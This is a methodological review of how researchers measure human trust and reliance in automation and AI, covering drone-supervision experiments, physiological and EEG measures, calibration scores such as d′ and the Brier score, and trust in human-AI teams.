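People tend to check a machine more if they trust it less, as *Trust in automation. Part II* found, but a check can also be part of the job. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, asked people to supervise four simulated drones that photographed soldiers in a desert town. Each participant flew four five-minute missions, one in each of these modes:

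- **manual:** the drones found targets, and the person classified them as friendly, neutral or enemy
- **advice:** the drones also suggested a classification
- **consent:** the drones filled in the classification, and the person confirmed or changed it
- **veto:** the drones classified the targets themselves, and the person could change the result afterwards

Participants could also photograph targets by hand. The researchers counted these photographs as a sign of distrust, by analogy with drivers who take the wheel from an automated car. The number of photographs differed between modes (p = 0.039) and was highest in advice mode, followed by consent mode. Trust ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.26), and a combined test of both measures fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

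The extra photographs may reflect distrust that the questionnaire did not detect, but they may also show that people were supervising the drones well. The drones failed to photograph two of the 26 targets in every mission, and taking a picture by hand was the approved way to record a target they had missed. Participants also found more of these missed targets in the advice and consent modes than in the other two. Counting photographs of missed targets separately from photographs of targets the drones had already recorded would help distinguish the two explanations, because only the latter duplicate the drones' work.

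Rebensky and colleagues removed six of their 49 participants because their trust ratings or photograph counts were at least two standard deviations from the average. Some of these people may have had unusually strong trust or distrust, and trust is what the experiment was meant to measure. Reporting the results both with and without them would be safer.

### Why reliance is not trust

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) recommends treating reliance as a separate construct, because people may have to rely on a machine they do not trust highly. A heavy workload is one common reason, and Rebensky and colleagues cite research in which busy people used automation even when they had little trust in it. Time pressure can have the same effect, but Kohn and colleagues report that people depend more on themselves when the stakes are high. According to Parasuraman and Riley, automation use is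 hard to predict because these influences interact and people differ widely.

A machine's design can also increase and decrease reliance at the same time. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial decisions. It does not predict which would produce more reliance, because a chatbot takes less effort to use but a dashboard makes the evidence easier to check.

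Self-confidence is the influence that researchers have worked out most precisely. Lee and Moray's rule, like Gao and Lee's model, compares it with trust. Under the rule, operators hand over control when their trust in the automation exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves.

Reliance can fall without any change in trust. In an invented example, five operators each rate their trust in a search drone at 70 out of 100, both before and after practising the search themselves, but the practice raises each operator's self-confidence by 12 points.

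| Operator | Trust, before and after | Self-confidence before | Choice before | Self-confidence after | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | Drone | 62 | Drone |
| B | 70 | 55 | Drone | 67 | Drone |
| C | 70 | 60 | Drone | 72 | Self |
| D | 70 | 65 | Drone | 77 | Self |
| E | 70 | 75 | Self | 87 | Self |

Use of the drone drops from 80% to 40%. An experimenter who recorded only the choices might conclude that trust had halved and try to fix the drone, even though participants' trust in it had not fallen.

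Lee and Moray also thought operators are reluctant to switch between manual and automatic control. Suppose the five operators switch only if their trust and self-confidence differ by more than five points. After practice, three would keep using the drone if the session started on automatic, but only one would turn it on if the session started on manual. So two laboratories could measure reliance of 60% and 20% in people with identical attitudes. Experimenters should report the starting mode or vary it between participants.

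An experimenter can test the rule by asking Lee and Moray's paired questions about trust and self-confidence before each decision. However, the rule leaves out workload and risk, and it assumes that a rating of 70 means the same on both questions. A regression can relax that assumption by giving trust and self-confidence separate weights.

Trust can also change without a clear change in reliance. In Eloy and colleagues' experiment, average trust ratings fell by about 0.3 points when the agent was less reliable, and by about the same amount when it stopped explaining itself. In each case, people moved about a third of a pin more per round, but neither change was significant (p = 0.12 and p = 0.09). The results are compatible with anything from almost no change to about 0.7 pins, so behaviour may still have changed. Eloy and colleagues suggest that the reliance score was less sensitive because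 two teammates had to agree on which pins to move.

### Do actions matter more than words?

Miller argues that rating scales measure only perceived trust, and cites experiments in which people's ratings did not match their actions. Under Miller's definition of trust, which builds on Mayer's, someone who only fills in a questionnaire has accepted no vulnerability and so has not shown trust. Miller therefore wants experiments to include a task with measurable results, a risk that participants know about and a real choice about whether to rely on the machine. Experiments on explanations should also use machines of different known quality, so that the experimenter can tell whether a rise in trust was justified.

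The argument is weaker if trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, because people can hold an attitude without making a choice. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) add that a record of choices cannot distinguish people who accept advice confidently from those who accept it with doubts.

Miller also wants to keep ratings, since a designer is unlikely to want an explanation that makes people rely on a system they say they distrust. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) combines the two approaches in an experiment on AI reasoning. Participants flag errors in the reasoning, say whether they agree with the verdict and rate whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

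The experimenter's purpose determines which kind of evidence should count for more. A rescue service that wants to know whether its crews will send out a drone should watch them decide under realistic workload, and does not need to infer their trust. But a designer who wants to change that decision needs to know its cause. Better training in manual search will not make crews trust the drone, and a more reliable drone may not change the decisions of crews who already trust it but prefer to fly themselves. Experimenters cannot tell from the crews' choices or ratings alone whether the crews were right to rely on the drone.

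### What an unpredictable machine adds

When a machine sometimes fails without warning, checking its work can be sensible even for someone who trusts it as much as it deserves. Suppose a drone misses 8% of targets, each missed target costs the team 100 points, and a check costs 3 points and always finds the target. A check saves 8 points on average, so an operator who knows the drone's exact reliability should check every time. In general, checking pays when

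probability of failure × cost of a failure > cost of a check

The experimenter can calculate this benchmark and treat only the checks beyond it as possible evidence of distrust. Varying the number of points deducted for each check makes the measure more informative. If an operator keeps checking until the deduction reaches 5 points, they are behaving as if the drone misses about 5% of targets, and the experimenter can compare this figure with the drone's actual miss rate.

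Early checks are weaker evidence of distrust than later ones, because they also teach the operator how the drone behaves. An operator who checks the first ten searches and then one in five may simply have been learning. Kohn and colleagues mention evidence that people also check more when they have too little to do, so the same drone may seem less trusted on a quiet mission than on a busy one.

Intervening also removes the evidence of what the machine would have done. If an operator takes control four minutes into a search, nobody sees whether the drone would have found the child. Leaving such searches out of the analysis makes the drone look better than it is if operators tend to interrupt the worst ones. For example, if an operator interrupts five of a drone's 20 searches and 14 of the other 15 succeed, the drone's apparent success rate is 93%. But if only two of the interrupted searches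 would have succeeded, its true rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%.

In a simulation, the experimenter can let a hidden copy of the drone finish each interrupted search to see whether it would have succeeded. A single copy is enough if the random draws are fixed. Otherwise, the experimenter can run a hundred copies from the moment of the takeover and count how many succeed. With a real drone, participants could ask to take over, knowing that the drone will finish the search anyway on a few randomly chosen occasions. This also gives people who distrust the drone a chance to see it succeed, but it is suitable only where a failure would do no harm.

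### Skin, heart and eyes

Researchers can record bodily signals without asking participants to make a choice or answer a question. Skin conductance, usually measured with two electrodes on the hand, rises when the sweat glands become more active. Stress and anxiety raise it, but so do pleasant excitement and hard mental work. A participant's skin may therefore respond the same way when a search drone finds a missing child as when it crashes.

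Heart rate has a similar weakness. In theory, a trusted partner should reduce a person's stress and workload, so the heart should react less when something goes wrong. Kohn and colleagues cite one driving experiment that successfully used heart-rate changes during a simulated accident as part of a composite measure of trust. Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, has been less successful. Stites and colleagues describe an experiment with a self-driving golf cart in which heart measures, behaviour and ratings largely failed to agree. One possible reason is that the heart measures covered the 20 seconds after each incident, while the other measures covered different periods.

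Gaze is more directly connected with trust, because people look at what they are monitoring. Researchers mark the part of the screen that shows the machine's work and record how often and how long participants look at it. Stites and colleagues also describe an experiment with an automated parking system in which people spent more time watching the system they said they trusted less. An unpredictable drone that keeps changing course also attracts attention by moving, so experimenters need to control for movement. They could compare it with a drone that varies its path just as much but succeeds more often.

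### A brain response to a machine's errors

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The response to a single event is hard to distinguish from the brain's other activity, so researchers often average many responses to the same kind of event, such as a machine's error.

Stites and colleagues recorded EEG from 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories while they watched a simulated machine-learning model identify letters. On each trial, an S or an H appeared in white, followed by the model's answer in yellow. Each person watched four blocks of 160 trials. The model was right 60% of the time in two blocks and 90% of the time in the other two. In one block at each accuracy level, the model did better on one letter than on the other. After each block, participants rated their trust in the model from 1 to 5.

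Trust ratings were higher for the 90% model, but only one of three brain responses followed the same pattern:

- An early negative response, 125 to 175 milliseconds after the answer appeared, was no different for errors and correct answers. An earlier study by Ewart de Visser and colleagues, on which this one was based, had found a difference.
- A positive response at 200 to 250 milliseconds was larger after errors, but it did not depend on the model's reliability.
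- A later positive response, at 500 to 700 milliseconds, was larger after errors, and the difference was greater for the 90% model.

The late response may reflect surprise. Errors were rarer with the 90% model, which made 16 per block, than with the 60% model, which made 64. Stites and colleagues point out that the response resembles the P300, a reaction to rare events that matter to the task. To separate surprise from trust, an experimenter could add equally rare events that are not errors, such as correct answers in an unusual colour. If these produced the same response, the response would be poor evidence of trust.

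The researchers also tested whether people with stronger brain responses gave different trust ratings. Only one of 12 correlations was significant: in the 60% block with uneven performance, people with a larger late response reported less trust (r = −0.49, p = 0.032). The researchers appear to have corrected their p-values for two tests, although they ran four for each type of response. Correcting for all 12 would raise this p-value to about 0.19. De Visser and colleagues had found that a larger earlier positive response was associated with more trust, but the new study did not replicate that result. Designers therefore cannot yet use the size of either response to judge how much someone trusts a machine.

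Participants in this experiment made no decisions based on the model's answers and had nothing to lose if it was wrong. Stites and colleagues chose this design to isolate the first reaction to an error, but the experiment does not show whether that reaction affects what people do next.

### Two people, one agent and blood flow in the brain

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Active areas receive more oxygenated blood, usually after a delay of several seconds, so fNIRS is slower than EEG. However, it is better at locating activity, and people can wear the sensors in a cap while they work.

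Eloy and colleagues used fNIRS in their crime-mapping game. The 38 students worked in 19 pairs, each with a pre-programmed agent, and earned a bonus based on their score. The researchers varied how reliable the agent was and whether it explained its choices over eight six-minute rounds. They analysed brain data from 35 people, using 42 measurement channels over four regions.

When the agent gave no explanations, activity increased in parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region linked to mental effort, and fell in part of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is linked to judging other people's intentions. The researchers suggest that without explanations people had to work harder but had less information to judge the agent by. Lower reliability changed activity in only one channel, again in the region linked to effort.

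These results are tentative. With 42 channels and a threshold of p < 0.05, about two would appear significant by chance, and the researchers report no correction for this. The reliability result is therefore no stronger than chance would produce. The effect of removing explanations is more convincing in one effort-related channel, where oxygenated blood rose and deoxygenated blood fell, as expected when brain activity increases.

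The researchers then compared the 15 seconds before a person moved one of the agent's pins with similar periods when the person left a pin alone. Activity in the dorsomedial region was higher before a move when the agent was reliable, and also when it explained itself. Eloy and colleagues take this as a sign that a system could predict distrust from brain data. But someone about to move a pin is also choosing a new place for it. A fairer comparison would have people press a button to accept each pin, and choose a new location only after rejecting one. The researchers also compared averages and have yet to test how well the signal predicts individual decisions.

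### Combining many signals

Some researchers feed many signals into one statistical model. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, the satellite-monitoring experiment, started with 680 possible predictors. These came from the heart, skin, breathing, eyes, brain, mouse clicks and background questionnaires, and also included the style of the system's explanations and participants' own ratings of how much they had relied on the system. The models kept about 320 predictors on average. Because the predictors were so varied, the accuracy of the full model does not show how much the body sensors contributed. Refitting the model without the sensor data and comparing the accuracy would show this.

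EEG alone may be enough to follow some changes in trust. In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from ten people who did a similar task and rated their trust every 30 seconds. Their hidden-state model's estimates correlated better with the ratings than those of two simpler models, but its errors were not significantly smaller than those of the one that also followed trust over time. They tested the model on new trials from the same people, each of whom had supplied ratings in 12 other trials of about 11 minutes, so the results may not carry over to a new operator.

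A sensor also has the weaknesses of whatever measure of trust its developers train it on. Faruqe, Watkins and Medsker (2020), in *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications*, trained a neural network on EEG and skin-conductance data from 45 people in a driverless-car simulation. They reduced 200 features to ten, nine from EEG and one from skin conductance. But they defined trust as a person's reaction to the machine, without trying to separate it from motives or self-confidence. By Lee and Moray's rule, their network could label a confident driver as distrustful. Faruqe and colleagues propose using such sensors in call centres to warn supervisors when experienced staff begin to doubt the computer's information, but a sensor that responds to stress may also trigger that warning when a caller shouts.

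### Separating trust from workload and arousal

No known brain signal is specific to trust. According to *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, researchers usually associate theta waves with working memory and mental fatigue, alpha waves with relaxation and wakefulness, and beta waves with attention and movement. When a drone starts to fail, the operator has to watch it more closely, make more corrections and perhaps worry about the result, so activity in all three EEG bands may change even if trust does not.

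The most useful remedy is to vary workload and the machine's reliability independently. For example, participants could work with a reliable or an unreliable drone while doing an easy or hard second task. The table shows invented figures for average skin-conductance responses per minute.

| | Easy second task | Hard second task |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable drone | 4 | 8 |
| Unreliable drone | 6 | 10 |

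The drone's reliability affects the signal by two responses per minute. But a sensor that counted more than seven responses per minute as distrust would flag everyone doing the hard task and nobody doing the easy one, regardless of which drone they had. An experiment with only the easy task would not have shown this.

An unreliable drone also creates extra work, so even this design does not completely separate the two. To balance the work, the experimenter can give people with the reliable drone an unrelated chore, such as answering a radio call, whenever the other group has to correct an error. To test for arousal, the experimenter can add exciting successes, such as the drone finding the dummy seconds before the deadline. If the signal rises as much after these successes as after failures, it probably reflects excitement.

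People also differ in their resting heart rate and skin conductance, so researchers compare each reading with one taken at rest. The satellite experiment took a resting measurement before every trial, which also helps correct for sensors that drift and participants who tire. Kohn and colleagues add that researchers should predict beforehand how a signal will change and when trust is relevant. This matters because, with hundreds of features to choose from, some will match the trust ratings by chance.

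Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking for tasks in which people's behaviour expresses trust, but advise against using skin conductance or heart rate as a main measure. They recommend brain measures mainly for researchers who study how trust works. A small laboratory tracking trust in a search drone should therefore buy an eye tracker before an EEG cap. It should also log every check and takeover, and ask for short ratings of trust, self-confidence and workload, which cost almost nothing.

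## Judging whether trust matches what the machine can do

Since higher trust is not always better, an experimenter has to compare people's trust with the machine's performance on the same task and under the same conditions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that calibration is a relation between what people think and what the machine can do, yet much research still reports only a single overall trust rating. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed attempts to improve calibration and found that the choice of measure often limited what researchers could conclude about those attempts.

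A trust rating can also match a machine's success rate by coincidence. An operator who rates every machine 80 will look perfectly calibrated with a drone that succeeds 80% of the time. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter standard from automation research, under which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The usual test is to vary how trustworthy the machine is and see whether people's reliance changes with it. If the operator still gives an 80 to a drone that fails half the time, the earlier match was a coincidence.

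### Matching on average and case by case

In an invented example, a machine classifies 100 photographs and gets 80 right. A person sees each answer and accepts or rejects it.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Rejected | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The person accepted 88% of the answers, which looks close to the machine's 80%. But they also accepted most of its errors:

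over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers = 12/20 = 60%

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected / all right answers = 4/80 = 5%

A person's acceptance rate can equal the machine's accuracy even if they can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If the machine gets 80 of 100 answers right, someone who accepts 80 at random would accept about 64 of the right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 80%. Someone who accepts only the 80 right answers would have the same acceptance rate but an over-reliance rate of zero.

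The two rates belong together, because a person can bring either one to zero by accepting everything or rejecting everything. A measure called d′ (d-prime) combines them into an estimate of how well the person tells right answers from wrong ones, however readily they accept answers in general. It uses a function, z, that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

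For the person in the table, d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.60) = 1.64 − 0.25, or about 1.39. Someone who accepts at random has a d′ of zero.

### What the person thought first

Some of the 12 accepted errors may have nothing to do with the machine, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers disagree about how to handle this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used over-reliance and under-reliance rates like those above. Another ten counted only cases where the person and the machine initially disagreed, and the other two classified every case by whether the machine's influence helped or harmed.

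Counting disagreements requires a first answer from the person, as the switching rate does. Suppose the person in the example was at first wrong on 20 of the 80 photographs that the machine got right, and switched to the right answer on 16 of them. On the 20 that the machine got wrong, the person was at first right on 15 and kept that answer on eight. On the other five they had made the same error as the machine. Then

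relative AI reliance = 16/20 = 80%

relative self-reliance = 8/15 = 53%

The person ignored a useful correction in 20% of the cases where one was available, so an under-reliance rate of 5% understates the problem. They also abandoned a right answer in 47% of the cases where the machine contradicted one. These figures are better evidence of the machine's influence, but they leave out the five shared errors, which would matter to a rescue service as much as any others. Experimenters should publish the counts for every combination so that readers can calculate the rates they need.

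In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants gave a first answer in at least some of their tasks. Asking for a first answer is impractical when a drone needs a decision in two seconds, and people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

### Scoring stated confidence

Accepting or rejecting an answer hides how sure the person was. The experimenter can instead ask, before revealing each outcome, how likely it is that the machine is right. The Brier score is the average squared distance between these forecasts and what happened:

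Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which applies the score to AI forecasts, gives reference scores of 0 for perfect forecasts, 0.25 for always saying 50%, and 1 for always being certain and wrong.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) explains that a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting their true belief. Lower scores are better, and someone who thinks the machine has a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they claim to be certain. An experimenter can therefore base a bonus on the Brier score without encouraging people to exaggerate.

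Suppose one participant says 80% for every photograph in the example. Their score is (80 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8²)/100 = 0.16. The person in the table says 90% for each answer they accept and 30% for each one they reject, and scores 0.13. The improvement is modest, but it reflects some ability to spot errors, which the first participant does not have.

Another common measure, expected calibration error, would rank the two participants in the opposite order. It groups cases by stated confidence, compares each group's confidence with the machine's success rate in that group, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. The participant who always says 80% has an error of zero. The participant in the table has an error of 3.6 percentage points, because the machine was right in 86% of the cases they rated at 90% and in 33% of those they rated at 30%. A participant can have a low calibration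 error without being able to tell which answers are wrong, so an experimenter should not report this measure alone.

All these scores require probabilities, so they suit a definition of trust as an expectation. A rating of 70 on an attitude scale does not mean a 70% chance of success, so comparing attitude ratings directly with probabilities is a mistake.

People can learn to judge a machine case by case if they get prompt feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answers to 50 visual puzzles, with the AI's stated confidence in each. Participants said whether each answer was correct and immediately learned the truth. The puzzles had no real solution, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. When the AI was overconfident, participants at first called 62% of its wrong answers correct, but only 19% by the last ten trials. When high confidence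 meant a probable error, 44% of participants never learned to use it. A real system's confidence is likely to separate right answers from wrong ones far less cleanly than this AI's did. Still, a participant's first ten trials are too few to show that they cannot calibrate their trust.

### How well does anyone know the machine?

Suppose a drone has found the test dummy in 16 of 20 searches, and an operator gives it a 65% chance on the next one. That estimate is 15 points below the drone's observed success rate, but 20 searches are too few to establish undertrust. Using the Wilson score, a standard method for 95% intervals, 16 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate of about 58% to 92%, which includes the operator's 65%. With 160 successes in 200 searches, the range would narrow to 74–85%, and the evidence of undertrust would be much stronger.

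Participants do not know the exact success rate the experimenter programmed into the drone, and they may have seen different numbers of failures, so it is fairer to compare each person's forecast with what they could reasonably have inferred. One simple rule adds one success and one failure to the record. Someone who has seen four successes in five flights would then estimate 5/7, or 71%, so a forecast of 70% would not show undertrust even if the drone's programmed rate is 80%.

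The measure of the person's reliance is also uncertain. If a participant accepts 12 of the machine's 20 errors, the 95% interval for their over-reliance rate is about 39% to 78%. Errors are scarcer when the machine is reliable: one that is right 95% of the time makes only about 20 errors in 400 cases. Experimenters often plant extra errors to get enough of them, but this makes the machine less reliable than the real one, and participants may rightly become more suspicious of it.

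A single success rate may also hide large differences between situations. Suppose a drone succeeds in 90% of searches over open fields and 50% of searches in woods. If three-quarters of its searches are over fields, its overall rate is 80%. An operator who expects 80% everywhere is right on average, but expects too little over fields and far too much in woods. If the next mission is entirely in woods, the operator's trust should be judged against the 50% rate rather than the overall rate.

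### One right answer or sixteen

Current language models are uneven in a similar way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four variants four times. For the same five models, this averaged 85.8%.

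The right figure for judging a participant's trust depends on the task. Single-try accuracy is the right standard for someone who asks for one answer and reads it. The stricter figure, which requires all 16 answers to be right, is closer to what matters when someone leaves an agent to process a batch of similar cases unattended. The gap between two models can change greatly with the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind (63.0% against 92.4%) on the stricter figure.

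If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would give 16 right answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The best models do better than that because their failures cluster on particular questions. Users may find it hard to learn which questions those are, because among the top 12 models, most families of similar questions with any failure had failures on just one of the four variants. Three right answers within a family are therefore limited evidence that the fourth will be right.

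How hard a question feels to a participant is also a poor guide to whether the model will get it right. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and the models did badly at counting objects in pictures, which people find easy. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. The people and the models answered partly different sets of questions, so only the ranking of the types is comparable. Even so, someone who trusts a model less as a question feels harder will often doubt it on questions it gets right.

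These percentages do not apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The differences between versions and settings matter more to an experimenter. Claude Fable 5.2 got all 16 answers right 73.7% of the time, compared with 49.7% for version 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when the researchers reduced its reasoning effort. During the project, requests for one older model also began going to its successor. After such a change, people's trust may match the old model rather than the one they are now using. Running a fixed set of test cases at the start and end of data collection, and after every known update, would show whether the machine's performance had changed.

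### A trivia tournament with AI teammates

Most calibration experiments use novices with little at stake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 23 experienced trivia players in two tournaments. They played in nine teams, over 24 matches, with 16 AI agents. Before playing, each team picked two agents, knowing them only by nickname.

The matches used two kinds of question to test two kinds of reliance. On the first, any person or AI could buzz in and answer. A wrong answer could lose the team five points and shut it out of the question, so teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. On the second, the team gave its own answer, saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer.

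The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI's answer was right 59.4% of the time, but the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Gor and colleagues report an under-reliance rate of 3.9% and an over-reliance rate of 1.7%, and conclude that when experts misjudge the AI, they mostly rely on it too little.

The breakdown of these rates weakens that conclusion. The 1.7% is a share of 666 cases in which the team's first answer was right. In 604 of them, an AI had given the same answer, so the team had little reason to abandon it. In the other 62, teams gave up the right answer 12.9% of the time. The 3.9% is a share of 998 cases in which the team was wrong and an AI offered the right answer, but in 820 of these the team was unsure of its own answer. When teams were confident and wrong, they kept their answer 16.9% of the time. The counts are also inconsistent,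 because the two groups cannot overlap, yet they add up to 1,664 and the paper reports only 1,440 such decisions.

The under-reliance rate was 64.5% when one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other AI was right. There were only 31 such cases, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 75%, but it is clearly far above the 2.0% in the remaining cases. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, two of the three available opinions favoured the team's answer, and siding with a majority is often sensible. Over-reliance and under-reliance rates are based on outcomes, so a reasonable decision that turns out badly still counts as an error.

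Muting raises the same difficulty. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting an AI, and those eight got 79% of what they could have gained had they known in advance how every question would go. Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment and 73% came too late, which Gor and colleagues take as a sign of over-reliance. But a team that has heard an AI buzz three times has very little evidence of how reliable it is. Waiting for more evidence may be good calibration, even if it turns out that muting sooner would have earned more points.

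### Showing a language model's uncertainty

Designers often try to improve calibration by showing people how uncertain the machine's output is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how detailed this information should be. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Everyone saw the same answers and could follow links or search the web before deciding.

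| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0% | 47.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.8% | 56.3% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 81.6% | 50.6% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 88.1% | 58.3% | 64.8% |

Word-level shading significantly raised agreement with the model, but people agreed more with both its right and wrong answers. The group percentages give a d′ of 0.97 with the shading and 0.99 without any uncertainty information, so the shading didn't make people better at telling which answers were wrong. Someone who measured only agreement might have concluded that the shading worked.

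Scores for each reasoning step barely changed agreement, but they led people to follow fewer links, do fewer searches and become less confident in their own answers. People may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the displays improved accuracy significantly.

This does not show that uncertainty displays are useless. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident even when they are wrong, and the team deliberately did not select answers whose uncertainty scores were good. The displays also differed in source and format, as well as in detail. The word-level figures came from the model's token probabilities and appeared as shading, while the other scores came from asking the model how sure it was and appeared as a bar or a diagram. The researchers defend this as realistic, but the source or the format could explain the differences in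 results. Before testing any such display, an experimenter should check whether the machine's uncertainty is higher for its wrong answers than for its right ones. If it isn't, even an attentive participant could not use it to calibrate their trust.

### Trust that is good enough

A team may not need exact calibration. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) proposes "satisficing" trust, meaning trust that reaches the minimum level the situation requires. Each teammate keeps a running estimate of the others' capability, predictability and integrity, and the team goes ahead once the relevant estimates pass a threshold. The paper compares these levels of trust to rungs on a ladder, with some tasks requiring a higher rung than others. Its working hypothesis is that trust across the whole team is only as high as its weakest part.

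*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* extends the idea to a whole mission, during which the level of trust required can change even if the person's trust does not. A slow rover mapping an empty building requires less trust than an unreliable drone flying near civilians. If trust is too low, the robot can try to raise it, or a person can take more control, which lowers the level required. If trust is too high for what the robot can do, a warning about the robot's limits can reduce that trust.

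The proposal fits the evidence that experimenters usually have. Suppose a rescue team should send the drone alone whenever its chance of success is above 50%. An operator who believes the chance is 65% and one who believes it is 90% will both send it. Sixteen successes in 20 support that choice, because the whole range from 58% to 92% is above 50%, so experimenters don't have to work out which operator's estimate is more accurate.

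Exact calibration does not always give the best results. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI overstated its confidence, which encouraged them to follow its advice. Overstated confidence could help only where people would otherwise underuse good advice, and the benefit may not last, since Li and Steyvers's participants learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials.

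A serious objection to satisficing is that a minimum level of trust doesn't rule out blind trust, which would meet any minimum. The 2026 version allows for trust to be too high, but a team can set an upper limit only if it knows what the robot can do. The team therefore still has to measure the robot's reliability, although a rough estimate may be enough.

A robot could also reach the threshold by apologizing and moving in step with the operator, which might raise trust without making the robot better at searching. By the causal standard, that trust is not calibrated, even if it happens to be at the right level.

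The thresholds also need evidence. The proposed approach relies on indirect signs of trust to avoid interrupting a real mission with questions. The main example is a study of 22 people, in which changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. But a person might also move in step with a robot because the room is narrow. Nobody has yet shown how much synchrony indicates sufficient trust for a particular task.

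To test whether people's trust is good enough, an experimenter can first work out from the consequences of success and failure how reliable the drone must be before it makes sense to send it alone. Some participants would then work with a drone clearly above that level and others with one clearly below it, with enough trials to tell the two apart. Trust is good enough if people send the better drone and hold back the worse one. If they send both, they trust each drone enough to use it, but their trust doesn't reflect how reliable it is.

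## Measuring trust in larger teams and field trials

A search for a missing child may involve several people and drones instead of one of each, and the number of trust ratings grows quickly with team size. If three people work with four drones, and each person rates every other member and the team as a whole, the experimenter collects 21 ratings: 12 of drones, six of other people and three of the team.

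*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, found that studies typically measure "team trust" by whether the humans trust the agents. This leaves out trust between the people, which can affect their trust in the machines. For example, an operator is more likely to believe a complaint about a drone if it comes from a colleague they trust.

### From single members to the whole team

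Trust in a team may differ from the average trust in its members. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) presents a scale and a model that connect the two. Suppose an operator rates four drones at 80, 80, 80 and 20, for an average of 65. If the search needs every drone to cover its sector, the operator may trust the team no more than the lowest-rated drone, as Hunt and colleagues' weakest-part hypothesis predicts. If the low-rated drone is only a spare, trust in the team may be close to 80. It is safer to ask operators directly how much they trust the team, and then test which combination of their individual ratings best predicts the answer.

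Averaging trust ratings across a team can also hide differences between its members. Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush argue in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration* that researchers should look at how widely trust in an AI teammate varies within a team. If two operators both rate their trust in a drone at 60, their average is the same as that of two operators who rate it at 90 and 30, but in the second team one person may send the drone out and the other call it back. Publishing each person's rating, or at least the range, shows this difference.

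Trust also passes from person to person. *TIP* (2023), a mathematical model of teams with several people and several robots, assumes that a person's trust in a robot depends on both direct experience and indirect experience through someone else. Guo and Yang's method of counting successes and failures can illustrate the difference. An operator with α = 8 for successes and β = 2 for failures has a trust of 8/10, or 0.80. If a failure adds 2 to β, seeing one lowers trust to 8/12, or 0.67. If the operator only hears about the failure from a colleague, and gives the report half the weight, trust falls to 8/11, or 0.73.

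To measure how one operator affects another's trust, the experimenter has to let one see the failure and the other only hear about it, and have both rate their trust before and after they talk. If both watch the drone crash, the experimenter can't tell how much of the second operator's reaction came from the first. The relationship between the operators may also matter. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) compares friends with strangers. A laboratory that lets volunteers bring a friend should record who did.

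### One faulty drone among four

A fault in one machine may also lower trust in the others. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, contrast two theories. Under component-specific trust, an operator judges each drone by its own record, while under system-wide trust, one drone's errors affect trust in all of them, even those that work perfectly. A 2009 experiment by Keller and Rice supported the system-wide theory, since errors by unreliable aids lowered people's trust in reliable ones. Researchers call this the contagion effect or the pull-down effect.

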